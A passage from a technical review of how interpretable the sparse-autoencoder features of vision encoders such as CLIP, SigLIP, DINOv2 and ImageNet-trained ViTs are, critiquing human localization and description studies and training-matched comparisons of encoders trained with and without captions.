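VGG16 and the ResNet-50 are indistinguishable on neurons, but the ResNet-50 leads by 3.6 points on dictionary directions, a statistically significant difference. VGG16 was slightly ahead on the automated score for neurons, at 89.3% against 87.4%.

To check whether the ResNet-50 mixes concepts more, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction $d$ lines up with a single neuron. In a layer with $n$ neurons, the measure is

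$$H(d)=\frac{\sqrt{n}-\lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ is the sum of the direction's coordinates and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is its length. With four neurons, a direction that uses only one of them scores 1, one that uses two equally scores 0.59, and one that uses all four equally scores 0. The average was 0.40 for the ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16. The ResNet-50's directions are therefore spread over more neurons, which would explain why testing its neurons underrates it.

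This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it rests on only two models. The ResNet-50's lead could also come from a difference in baselines, since the researchers found that matching the categories only partly solved the elimination problem, and they didn't repeat the test with uninformative images. The advantage of directions over neurons has more support. Using a score based on image similarity, Klindt and colleagues also found that directions from a clustering method were more coherent than neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50. The size of the advantage seems to depend on the layer. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested SAEs in 2024, the features scored about the same as the neurons in a GoogLeNet layer where neurons already averaged 0.91, but reached 0.92 in a ResNet-50 layer where neurons averaged 0.85.

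This matters for the CLIP pairs because training with text may well change how much each neuron mixes concepts. Crabbé and colleagues found that CLIP represents more concepts than classifiers of the same architecture. If it has to fit them into the same number of neurons, each neuron will probably respond to more of them, and a test of neurons will underrate CLIP. So CLIP could have clearer concepts than the classifiers even though the scores within each pair are similar. Finding out would require testing dictionary directions or SAE features from both. Colin and colleagues did this in 2026, replacing the forced choice with tasks in which people locate and describe features.

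## Tests in which people locate and describe features

To avoid the problems with single neurons and forced choices, Colin and colleagues tested SAE features in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* and gave participants no wrong image to rule out. In one task, participants clicked on a new image where they expected a feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. Unlike the forced-choice studies, this study included self-supervised encoders as well as language-supervised and label-supervised ones.

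### Choosing features from the same images

The study compares six vision transformers. Two learned from labels (a ViT-S and a ViT-B), two from text (CLIP and SigLIP) and two from images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3). All are ViT-B size except the ViT-S, which is half as wide. For each encoder, the researchers trained a TopK SAE on the patch vectors of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Each SAE keeps 38 features per patch and has a dictionary ten times as wide as the encoder's vectors, which gives 3,840 features for the ViT-S and 7,680 for the others.

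The researchers used a shared set of images to find features with similar roles in different encoders. If they had picked features at random, they might have compared a dog feature in one encoder with a texture feature in another.

1. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output to recognise the ImageNet categories.
2. They sorted the 1,000 categories into 559 broader classes and drew one image from each.
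3. For each image, they estimated how much each feature $i$ contributed to the classifier's prediction $y$ by multiplying the feature's strength by the gradient, $z_i\,\partial y/\partial z_i$. A feature contributes a lot if it is strongly active and the prediction is sensitive to it.
4. They kept the three features that contributed most, skipping any that were active on more than 10% of all patches.

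This gave 1,677 image-feature pairs for each encoder. Some features came up for several images, so the number of different features ranged from 545 for CLIP (7% of its dictionary) to 1,305 for the ViT-B (17%). The results therefore describe the features that matter most for classifying ImageNet pictures, and provide little evidence about what share of all features people can understand.

Most features received only a few responses. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, the researchers had found that testing more neurons stabilised an encoder's average sooner than testing each neuron more often. They recruited about 440 people through the website Prolific and analysed some 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a normal time. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver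 and Serre report that 228 people did the clicking task, about 40 for each encoder.

In both tasks, participants saw a synthetic image that activates the feature, nine real images that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each real image. The heatmaps come from RISE, a program that hides random parts of an image many times and records how the feature's strength changes. Parts that affect the feature's strength appear hot.

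### How the researchers scored a click

The clicking task measures localizability. The program makes a heatmap of the new image, which the participant doesn't see, and smooths it slightly. Let $v$ be the heat where the participant clicked, and let $p$ be the share of pixels that are no hotter than $v$. Let $p_\mu$ be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the image's average heat. The score is

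$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5.

Suppose the feature responds to turtle shells, and the new image shows a turtle on a log. In this image, 70% of the pixels are below the average heat. One participant clicks near the edge of the shell, on a pixel at least as hot as 91% of the image, and scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.91 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.85. Another clicks on the log, on a pixel at least as hot as only 35% of the image, and scores 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25.

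Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as the chance level for every feature, but random clicks don't always average 0.5. In the turtle picture, 70% of random clicks would land on pixels below the average heat and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would average 0.75, giving an overall average of 0.40. In general, the chance level is $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels below the average heat, so it equals 0.5 only if that share is half. Features that are active in one small spot usually have a higher $p_\mu$ and so a lower chance level, which puts encoders with such features at a slight disadvantage.

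But people don't guess at random. Someone who doesn't know what a feature responds to will probably click on the main object. This would score well whenever the feature is active somewhere on that object, as features that help to recognise its category often are. The instructions warned participants that the feature might have nothing to do with the main object, but some may still have guessed this way. The researchers could measure the effect of such guesses by replacing the nine example images with uninformative ones, as they did for the forced-choice task, but they report no such test for clicks.

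### How they scored a description

For the description task, the researchers chose about 300 features per encoder, spread evenly from the least to the most localizable. They collected 4,470 short descriptions from participants, who rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. They called the resulting two-part measure "nameability" in the first version of the paper and "semanticity" in the later one.

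The first part, plausibility, measures how well a description fits the feature's images. A program cuts a small square around the hottest point in each of the nine images. A CLIP ViT-B/16 turns each square into a vector $I_i$ and the description into a vector $T$, both of length one, and the score is their average similarity:

$$P=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{i=1}^{9} T\cdot I_i .$$

The scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and the chance level is 0.19, the average score when a description is paired with the images of a different feature. Scoring on small squares instead of full images favors more specific descriptions. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 on the full images, but on the squares "stingray" scored 0.261 and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored 0.29.

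The second part, agreement, measures how similarly different people describe a feature. The language model MPNet turns each description into a vector, and the score is the average similarity over all pairs of descriptions. If two people write "turtle shell" and "the shell of a turtle" while a third writes "wet mud", the three similarities might be 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, for an agreement of 0.47.

Neither part checks whether the description also fits images that don't activate the feature. If a feature is active only on dogs' collars and everyone writes "dog", agreement will be high, and plausibility may be too, since the squares probably show parts of dogs. Chiaburu and colleagues' description score is stricter in this respect, because it tests how well a description predicts where the feature is and isn't active.

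### Scores for the six encoders

The table gives the median localizability, as a percentage, and the median scores for the descriptions. Confidence is an average.

| | ViT-S (labels) | ViT-B (labels) | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
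| Confidence (1–5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

Averaging the encoders of ViT-B size by type of supervision shows almost no difference between training with text and training on images alone.

| Supervision | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (CLIP, SigLIP) | 75.6 | 0.2595 | 0.442 |
| Images alone (DINOv2, DINOv3) | 75.3 | 0.2595 | 0.446 |
| Labels (ViT-B) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |

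On average, the language-supervised and purely visual encoders differ by only 0.3 points of localizability, but CLIP and SigLIP differ by 8.3 points, and the two DINO encoders by 8.6. CLIP scores 8.7 points higher than DINOv2, while SigLIP scores 8.2 points lower than DINOv3, so a study that compared only one of these pairs would have found a lead for either language supervision or purely visual training, depending on the pair. Many of the studies discussed earlier compare only one encoder of each kind, so their results could easily depend on which ones they chose.

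The similar averages don't prove that text has no effect. With only two encoders of each kind, chance could hide a real difference, and the paper reports no statistical test of text against images alone. Even differences of seven or eight points may not be reliable. *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) used the same clicking task and found scores of 71.2 for DINOv2 and 78.1 for DINOv3, but the difference was not statistically significant after accounting for image difficulty and participant skill. The main study is therefore evidence against a large benefit from text, but it could have missed a benefit of several points.

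The ViT-B scored significantly higher than each of the four encoders that learned from text or from images alone. Colin and colleagues first wrote that these four were less interpretable than both label-supervised encoders. In a later version, they limited this claim to encoders of the same size, because the ViT-S led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than a point on localizability. The ViT-S still scored higher than all four on plausibility and agreement.

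Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest localizability and agreement. People can therefore feel that they understand a feature when they don't. This is a reason for caution about studies in which researchers name each feature from its top images without testing the name on new images.

### Other ways of scoring descriptions and clicks

Scoring the descriptions with CLIP could favour CLIP's own features, for the same reason that automatic naming with CLIP could. Colin and colleagues therefore scored all the descriptions again with six other models that compare images with text. Each model has its own scale, so scores can be compared only within a row.

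| Scoring model | ViT-B | Average of DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Average of CLIP and SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.261 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.204 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.239 | 0.222 | 0.216 |
| OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-B | 0.354 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| SigLIP | 0.082 | 0.044 | 0.033 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| BLIP | 0.396 | 0.371 | 0.290 |

(The first row gives text a tiny lead because the paper's appendix lists CLIP's plausibility as 0.269 instead of 0.266.)

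The encoders trained on images alone have the higher average with all six alternative scoring models. The gap is small except with BLIP, where both DINO encoders also rank above CLIP. All the scoring models were trained on images with text, so any bias towards encoders trained in the same way should have favoured CLIP and SigLIP. There may be some bias towards CLIP itself, which ranks first among the four encoders with all the CLIP and OpenCLIP scorers but not with SigLIP or BLIP. But SigLIP's features come last even when SigLIP is the scorer. Agreement doesn't depend on any model trained on images, and it also shows no advantage for the encoders trained with text.

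The choice of heatmap matters more. The researchers rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, which also hides parts of the image but measures how strongly the feature's activation depends on each part.

| Heatmap | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| HSIC | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

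Lower scores were to be expected, because participants had learned where each feature was active from RISE heatmaps. But the ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the ViT-S falls below both CLIP and DINOv3. The average for text drops to 65.0, compared with 68.7 for images alone. Colin and colleagues conclude that the broad order of the encoders is the same, which is fair for the top and bottom of the list. But the size of the label-supervised encoders' lead in localizability depends on how one decides where a feature is active.

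### A second SAE for each encoder

To check how much the scores depend on the SAE's random seed, the researchers used the second set of SAEs mentioned earlier. They called a feature stable if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some direction in the second dictionary. This threshold is loose, since two directions almost 60 degrees apart can meet it, but unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space would seldom be that close. They then recomputed localizability using only the stable features.

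| Encoder | Stable features | Localizability, all features | Localizability, stable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 64.6% | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ViT-B | 80.4% | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| DINOv2 | 83.7% | 71.0 | 69.8 |
| DINOv3 | 50.7% | 79.6 | 79.1 |
| CLIP | 50.1% | 79.7 | 76.4 |
| SigLIP | 76.6% | 71.4 | 74.3 |

Training with text does not explain why SAE features are less reproducible for CLIP than for DINOv2. Features from DINOv3, which is trained without text, are about as unstable as CLIP's, and those from SigLIP, which is trained with text, are nearly as stable as DINOv2's.

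With stable features only, text-supervised encoders average 75.4 and purely visual encoders average 74.5, so the two groups still score about the same. However, CLIP's lead over SigLIP falls from 8.3 points to 2.1, so much of that lead comes from features that another training run might not have produced. These features could still represent something real in CLIP, so a stronger test would repeat the clicking task with features from the second dictionaries.

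SAE reconstruction quality doesn't explain the ranking in any simple way. The SAEs for the two label-supervised encoders capture about 71% of the variance, the lowest of the six, while SigLIP's captures 90%. If poor reconstruction made features harder to understand, the label-supervised encoders should have scored worst, but they didn't.

### The advantage of learning ImageNet's labels

The study relies on ImageNet at almost every stage. The SAEs were trained on ImageNet images, the new images come from ImageNet classes, and the researchers chose features by how much they help to recognise ImageNet categories. The label-supervised encoders were trained for this same task. An encoder trained to tell mud turtles from other turtles is likely to develop a feature for some visible part of a mud turtle, and the selection method will then pick that feature. CLIP may recognise the turtle through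 features it developed for matching images to captions, and these may be broader or harder to point to.

Colin and colleagues don't say exactly which training data their label-supervised encoders used, only that the encoders came from timm, a public library of vision models. Timm has several versions of the ViT-B. According to Hugging Face's *vit_base_patch16_224.augreg_in1k*, one was trained only on the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories. According to Hugging Face's *Model card for vit_base_patch16_224.augreg2_in21k_ft_in1k*, another was trained first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000. This second version classifies 85.1% of ImageNet pictures correctly in Hugging Face's *Searching for better (Full) ImageNet ViT Baselines*. The ViT-B in the study reached only 78.9%, which suggests that it was trained on the 1,000 categories alone.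 The comparison isn't conclusive, because the researchers trained their own linear classifier instead of using the one that came with the encoder. But either version would have been trained on the same categories that the researchers later used to choose features.

If the ViT-B was trained only on ImageNet, its training images were also much less varied than those of the other encoders. CLIP and SigLIP have to represent logos, screenshots, diagrams and anything else that people post online with a caption. An ImageNet-only ViT-B can use all its capacity for the kinds of pictures in the test.

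Because encoders trained with text and encoders trained without it both fall below the ViT-B, Colin and colleagues argue that the cause is training on a very large and general collection, rather than either training signal. Such training might produce "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people. That is possible, but the study can't separate this effect from the ImageNet advantage. It also can't rule out that category labels themselves make features clearer, in which case the type of supervision would matter. Testing an encoder trained with labels on a collection as broad as CLIP's would help to decide between these explanations, as would repeating the study with images and categories from another source, such as the scenes in Places365.

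The ImageNet advantage should matter much less when comparing training with text to training on images alone, because neither CLIP nor DINOv2 learned to predict ImageNet's labels. The comparison still isn't entirely neutral, since Oquab and colleagues chose DINOv2's training images partly for their resemblance to ImageNet. The test also leaves out features such as the one for Brazil, as the concept lists in Broden and COCO do, because these features contribute little to recognising a mud turtle or a traffic light. The equal scores therefore mainly concern features for objects, their parts and their surroundings.

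### Features that are active in one small area

To explain the differences between encoders, Colin and colleagues measured locality, which is how much a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. They used the sparsity formula from their 2024 study, but applied it to the pixels of a heatmap instead of dictionary directions. If $k$ of 100 pixels are equally hot and the rest are at zero, the formula gives $(10-\sqrt{k})/9$, which is 0.89 for 4 hot pixels and 0.11 for 81. Across the six encoders, average locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82).

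It makes sense that people find it easier to understand a feature that points to one spot, but the scoring may also contribute to these correlations. Plausibility uses only a small square around the hottest point of each image. For a feature active on photographs taken at night, the square might show only a dark piece of wall, and the correct description would fit it poorly. Scoring the full images should reduce this problem, and the ViT-B still scored higher that way (0.277, compared with 0.250 to 0.260 for the four encoders trained on text or images alone).

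*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) suggests why some features are hard to locate. The study tested whether a feature stays in place when its surroundings change slightly. It took two overlapping crops of an image, one patch apart, and compared where the feature was active in the region they share. The pixels there are identical, so a feature that responds only to local content should be active in the same places. The Contextual Dependency Score is the distance the activation moves, averaged over five images, divided by the diagonal of the shared region. In a CLIP ViT-B/16, the shared region is 13 patches wide and its diagonal is about 18.4 patches, so a feature whose activation moves 9 patches on average scores 0.49.

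Most of CLIP's SAE features had low scores and marked recognisable objects or parts. But 7,247 of the 24,576 features in the ViT-B/16 scored above the cut-off of 0.14. These were mostly active on a few patches with unusually large vectors, which seem to store information about the whole image. Such patches often lie in plain background areas, and their positions can change when the crop moves by a single patch. No participant could predict where such a feature would be active, even if they understood what it represented. A low localizability score therefore doesn't always mean a feature is meaningless.

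Ro and colleagues found both stable and unstable features in DINOv2, SigLIP2 and DeiT3, a label-supervised transformer, so no kind of supervision prevents unstable features. They set the cut-off separately for each CLIP model, so their counts can't show which kind of supervision produces more unstable features. Applying one cut-off to the features that Colin and colleagues tested would show how much of SigLIP's and DINOv2's low localizability comes from features that move.

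### Human similarity judgments and task performance

The second property associated with higher scores was agreement with people about broad similarities. In the THINGS dataset, people saw three pictures of different objects and picked the odd one out. The researchers checked how often each encoder's vectors led to the same choice, where guessing would give 33%. CLIP and SigLIP, both trained with text, had the highest and lowest agreement, at 50.7% and 40.8%. The ViT-B reached 50.6%, DINOv3 43.3% and DINOv2 41.9%.

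This agreement correlated with localizability (0.84) and plausibility (0.85). Agreement about finer differences, such as which of two versions of a scene looks more like a third, did not predict either. The researchers also found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at classifying images, dividing them into regions or telling which patches belong to the same object. They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

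These conclusions are fragile because they rest on only six encoders. Colin and colleagues report correlations of 0.84 for similarity judgments and −0.48 for ImageNet accuracy, and describe them as rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the encoders. But these values match the ordinary correlations computed from the published scores, and the rank correlations are quite different.

| Property | Ordinary correlation with localizability | Rank correlation with localizability |
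|---|---|---|
| Agreement on broad similarities (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.75 |
| Share of variance the SAE captures | −0.76 | −0.77 |

With six encoders, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these correlations is significant. By this measure, an encoder's ImageNet accuracy predicts its localizability about as well as its agreement with people does, except that more accurate encoders score lower. The SAE's reconstruction predicts it equally well, although nobody has proposed reconstruction as an explanation. The study therefore can't show which of these properties matters, or establish that capability has no connection with interpretability. Locality has the highest correlations, but the researchers acknowledge that it may vary with other properties across so few encoders.

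In their workshop paper, Colin and colleagues tested a version of DINOv2 that other researchers had trained further on human judgments about which images look more alike. Its localizability was 86.8, compared with 71.2 for the original, a significant difference. An encoder can therefore reach the ViT-B's level without learning from captions or category labels, though this one did learn from human judgments of similarity.

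The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only broad similarities matter, because the further training used NIGHTS, one of the datasets of finer judgments that had failed to predict interpretability across the six encoders. The result may be due to a change in locality, since Colin and colleagues found that the new features were active in smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the image. They also found the features visually less rich, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. Participants in this experiment only clicked on images, so it doesn't show whether the new features were easier to describe. An encoder could do very well at this task with simple features for small visible details, while an abstract feature for accidents, which CLIP seems to have learned from text, might be much harder to point to.

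## Encoders trained on the same images with and without text

Most of the comparisons so far used released encoders, which differ in much more than whether they were trained with text. Any of the other differences could create a gap that looks like an effect of text, or hide a real effect. In a training-matched comparison, researchers train two encoders with the same architecture on the same images and give captions to only one of them. Several teams have done this, but they measured whole embeddings and task performance, so their results are only indirect evidence about individual features.

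### Other differences between released encoders

The table covers the encoders that appear most often in the feature studies. The number after each slash is the patch width in pixels.

| | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 400 million | WebLI, a very large web collection | 142 million | 1.7 billion, plus other sets | Usually 1.28 million |
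| Selection | Text contains one of 500,000 search terms | Web images with text | 79% come from ImageNet or resemble its pictures | Instagram posts balanced by appearance; ImageNet alone fills 10% of training | People sorted them into categories |
| Images seen, counting repeats | 12.8 billion | 45 billion | 1.9 billion | About 4 billion | Varies |
| Versions in the feature studies | ResNet-50, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/16 and others | ViT-S/14, ViT-B/14 | ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50, ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 |
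| Vectors in the SAE studies | Class token or patches | Mostly patches | Class token or patches | Image average or patches | Patches |

Text affected which images CLIP was trained on, as well as its loss. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The training set therefore contained many pictures of things people write about, which may include flags and famous buildings. These pictures could give CLIP features for countries even if the captions added nothing.

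DINOv2's images have a different bias. To find web pictures like those in labelled datasets, Oquab and colleagues used an encoder trained on ImageNet-22k, a collection with about 22,000 categories. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the full list of sources, which includes the 14.2 million pictures of ImageNet-22k, 56.8 million that resemble them, and 41.0 million that resemble the usual ImageNet training set, about 32 for each photograph in that set. These make up 79% of the total. Another million resemble the bird photographs in CUB, and a million more resemble the pictures in Caltech 101.

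*DINOv3* (2025) describes training that similarly favored ImageNet. Its developers started from about 17 billion Instagram images, grouped them by appearance and sampled evenly from the groups. They also added public datasets, and one training step in ten used only ImageNet photographs. The largest model trained for a million steps of 4,096 images each, so it went through ImageNet about 320 times.

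DINOv2 and DINOv3 didn't learn ImageNet's labels, but they trained on many images like those collected to illustrate the labels. This should favour them when the probing images come from ImageNet. DINOv2 should also benefit when researchers use CUB, as Klotz and colleagues did, or Caltech 101, as Chiaburu and colleagues did. The choice of training images can have large effects. Oquab and colleagues found that the same architecture recognised species in one wildlife collection with 82.3% accuracy when trained on the selected images, but 68.0% when trained on 142 million unselected web images. Colin and colleagues say that training data might affect interpretability, but they didn't study it.

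The larger encoder should have an advantage, and in the study by Klotz and colleagues that was CLIP. But encoders of the same size can also differ in how they were trained. The smaller DINOv2 models learned to reproduce the outputs of a model with 1.1 billion weights, and the smaller DINOv3 models learned from one with 6.7 billion. Oquab and colleagues found that a DINOv2 ViT-L trained this way did better on all 12 benchmarks than one trained from scratch. It isn't clear whether training a model to reproduce a larger one's outputs makes its features easier or harder to understand.

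Smaller patches divide an image into a finer grid. An image 224 pixels wide has 256 patches in DINOv2, 196 in a ViT-B/16 and 49 in a ViT-B/32, so a DINOv2 feature can mark a small object more precisely. This should slightly favour DINOv2 in localizability tests, although DINOv2 came last of six encoders in the one large test.

The choice between the class token and the patches probably matters more. CLIP's loss uses only one vector for the whole image, so nothing directly requires a patch's vector to describe that patch. DINOv2's loss does require this, because the student has to match the teacher's output on patches hidden from it. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared released encoders as parts of vision-language models and found that DINOv2's patch vectors matched the content of their patches much better than CLIP's did. In one example,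 a CLIP patch activated a "cat" feature although the cat was elsewhere in the picture. Studies that train SAEs on patches should therefore favour DINOv2, while those that use the class token should be fairer to CLIP.

CLIP still beat DINOv2 by 8.7 points in the clicking task, even though that study used patches. This may be because the heatmaps can highlight the cat even when the feature is active at the wrong patches.

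### What a matched comparison has to hold constant

Using the same images removes only some of these differences. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR, the self-supervised method most like it. The two have nearly the same loss, but SimCLR matches an image with another distorted copy of itself instead of with a caption. They used a ResNet-50 for both and tuned each method's settings separately.

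The researchers also had to match the distortions. CLIP normally only crops and resizes its training images, while SimCLR also flips them, blurs them and changes their colours. With only cropping and resizing, average accuracy fell by 10% for CLIP and 50% for SimCLR. Matching the images but not the distortions could therefore lead to a wrong conclusion about text. The researchers couldn't remove a few other differences. For example, CLIP needs a separate network for text, and CLIP compared each image with half as many wrong partners as SimCLR did.

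CLIP and SimCLR were first trained on the roughly 120,000 photographs in COCO, each of which has five captions. Linear classifiers trained on the resulting vectors for 12 other image collections had an average accuracy of 57.5% for CLIP, 56.0% for SimCLR and 47.2% for an encoder trained with COCO's object labels. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when one of a photograph's five captions was chosen at random each time the photograph was used in training.

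Whether captions helped the encoder depended on the amount of data. With fewer than about 50,000 COCO images, captions made it worse. The threshold was higher for two collections of web images, at about 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC, which consists of Flickr photographs with their titles. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how well the captions describe the pictures. They estimate that one COCO image-caption pair is as useful as two from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

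This ranking might not hold for abstract concepts. COCO's captioners were told to describe the important parts of the picture and leave out proper names. Conceptual Captions replaces names with general terms, so "Justin Timberlake" becomes "pop artist". A CLIP model trained on either collection would have little chance of learning from its captions that a flag and a pavement both belong to Brazil. Flickr titles are poorer descriptions of the pictures, but they may well name the country. A matched test of whether text produces features like CLIP's Brazil feature therefore needs captions that contain such names.

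### CLIP and DINO on ten million images

Liu and colleagues trained CLIP and the original DINO on the same 10 million images from DataComp, a public collection of captioned web pictures. Both encoders were ViT-B/16 models trained from random weights for 20 passes through the images, with the same optimiser and learning rate. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained linear classifiers on their vectors. The table gives accuracy in percent, alongside the results for the released versions.

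| Test | Released CLIP | Released DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| Car models | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| Bird species (CUB) | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flower species | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

The released CLIP's lead over DINO on ImageNet disappears when both kinds of encoder are trained on the same images, so text doesn't seem to explain it. On cars, the lead stays at about 20 points, which is strong evidence that training with text helps encoders tell car models apart. This is probably because web captions often name the make and model. DINO learns by matching crops of the same photograph, which can't teach it that a red car and a blue one are the same model.

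Liu and colleagues conclude that text generally helps with fine distinctions, but flowers are an exception. CLIP's 6.5-point lead on flowers becomes a 2-point deficit when the encoders are trained on the same images. People who post pictures of flowers may seldom name the species. If so, text helps an encoder separate the categories that captions name, and its effect on nameable features would also vary by subject.

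The matched encoders were each trained on about 200 million images, counting repeats, compared with 12.8 billion for OpenAI's CLIP. The results may not hold at CLIP's scale. The shared settings may also suit one method better than the other, since Liu and colleagues, unlike Santurkar and colleagues, don't report tuning the settings separately for each method.

Liu and colleagues compared how the two encoders arrange images by looking for pairs of images with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. These pairs are the main evidence that CLIP groups images more by object type and visible text, and DINO more by colour and style. DINO's use of colour is surprising because its training distorts the colours of the image crops, which should make the encoder less sensitive to colour.

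But these are selected examples. Ten million images form about 50 trillion pairs, so a search can find examples of almost any kind of disagreement. The fixed thresholds also mean different things in each encoder. If unrelated images have an average similarity of 0.4 in CLIP and 0.1 in DINO, a similarity below 0.5 is ordinary in CLIP but may be high in DINO.

### Raw similarities of letters and patterns

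Liu and colleagues supported these examples with two small tests. In the first, each image contained a different letter or digit. The average similarity between the images was 0.713 for CLIP and 0.877 for DINO, so CLIP seemed to separate the characters better. In the second, the images contained simple patterns such as grids and dots. The averages were 0.497 for CLIP and 0.478 for DINO, which the researchers took as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure.

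These comparisons use raw similarities, which anisotropy can distort. If unrelated images have an average similarity of $b$ in an encoder, the rough correction used for MS turns a similarity $s$ into $(s-b)/(1-b)$. Liu and colleagues don't report $b$ for either encoder. The table shows what would happen if $b$ were 0.40 for CLIP and 0.10 for DINO.

| | CLIP, raw | DINO, raw | CLIP, corrected | DINO, corrected |
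|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and digits | 0.713 | 0.877 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Patterns | 0.497 | 0.478 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

With these values, CLIP separates the patterns better too. The pattern result is easy to reverse, since with DINO at 0.10, any CLIP value above about 0.13 would reverse it. The letter result is much more robust, since with CLIP at 0.40, DINO's value would have to exceed 0.74.

One comparison avoids the problem. The corrected distance between two images is

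$$1-\frac{s-b}{1-b}=\frac{1-s}{1-b},$$

so $b$ cancels if we divide the distance between letters by the distance between patterns in the same encoder. The result is 0.287 / 0.503 = 0.57 for CLIP and 0.123 / 0.522 = 0.24 for DINO. CLIP therefore separates letters more strongly relative to patterns than DINO does. The data don't support the further claim that DINO separates patterns better than CLIP.

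Even the letter result isn't clear evidence of abstraction, because "A" and "B" differ in shape and an encoder can learn to tell them apart without learning what any word means. The result fits well with CLIP's ability to read.

The gap between CLIP and DINO was also largest on reading text when Liu and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model and asked it questions about pictures. CLIP scored 47.5% and DINO 40.0% on questions about written text, but their scores were within half a point on general questions, on reasoning, and on documents and charts. With a different language model, CLIP led by about 4 points on both written text and general questions.

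Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's hardly changed the overall score (41.4% with CLIP's loss, 40.8% with SigLIP's). This suggests that CLIP's 8.3-point lead over SigLIP in the clicking task may have more to do with training data than with the loss, although answering questions is a very different test from clicking.

### Two billion images without captions

Fan and colleagues made a similar comparison at a much larger scale. They trained CLIP encoders on 2 billion captioned pictures from MetaCLIP, a public collection built to reproduce CLIP's data. They also used DINOv2's method to train other encoders, called Web-DINO, on the same pictures without the captions. The encoders in both groups had 1 to 7 billion weights. The researchers then froze each encoder, connected it to the same language model, trained the combination on the same questions and answers, and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks.

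| Weights | CLIP | Web-DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| 2 billion | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 |

CLIP hardly improved with size, while Web-DINO improved steadily and overtook it at 5 billion weights. Web-DINO's improvement seems to depend partly on the variety of its training images, since larger models did no better than smaller ones when Fan and colleagues trained it on ImageNet alone. Most feature studies use a ViT-B, which has fewer than 100 million weights. CLIP leads by 3.3 points at the smallest size in the table, so text could well matter more for the encoders in those studies than for the largest ones.

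Fan and colleagues trained CLIP and Web-DINO with the published settings for each, so the methods differed in more than captions. CLIP used batches of 32,768 images and Web-DINO used batches of 3,072, and their learning rates also differed. These settings suit each method, but they make the comparison less closely matched than the one in Liu and colleagues' study.

CLIP's main advantage was again in reading. With 7 billion weights and 2 billion training images, it averaged about 35 on the benchmarks for written text and charts, compared with 31 for Web-DINO. Web-DINO reached 39 after training on 8 billion images. Fan and colleagues then tested whether an encoder could learn to read from images alone. They used a vision-language model to select images that contained text and retrained a 2-billion-weight Web-DINO model on them.

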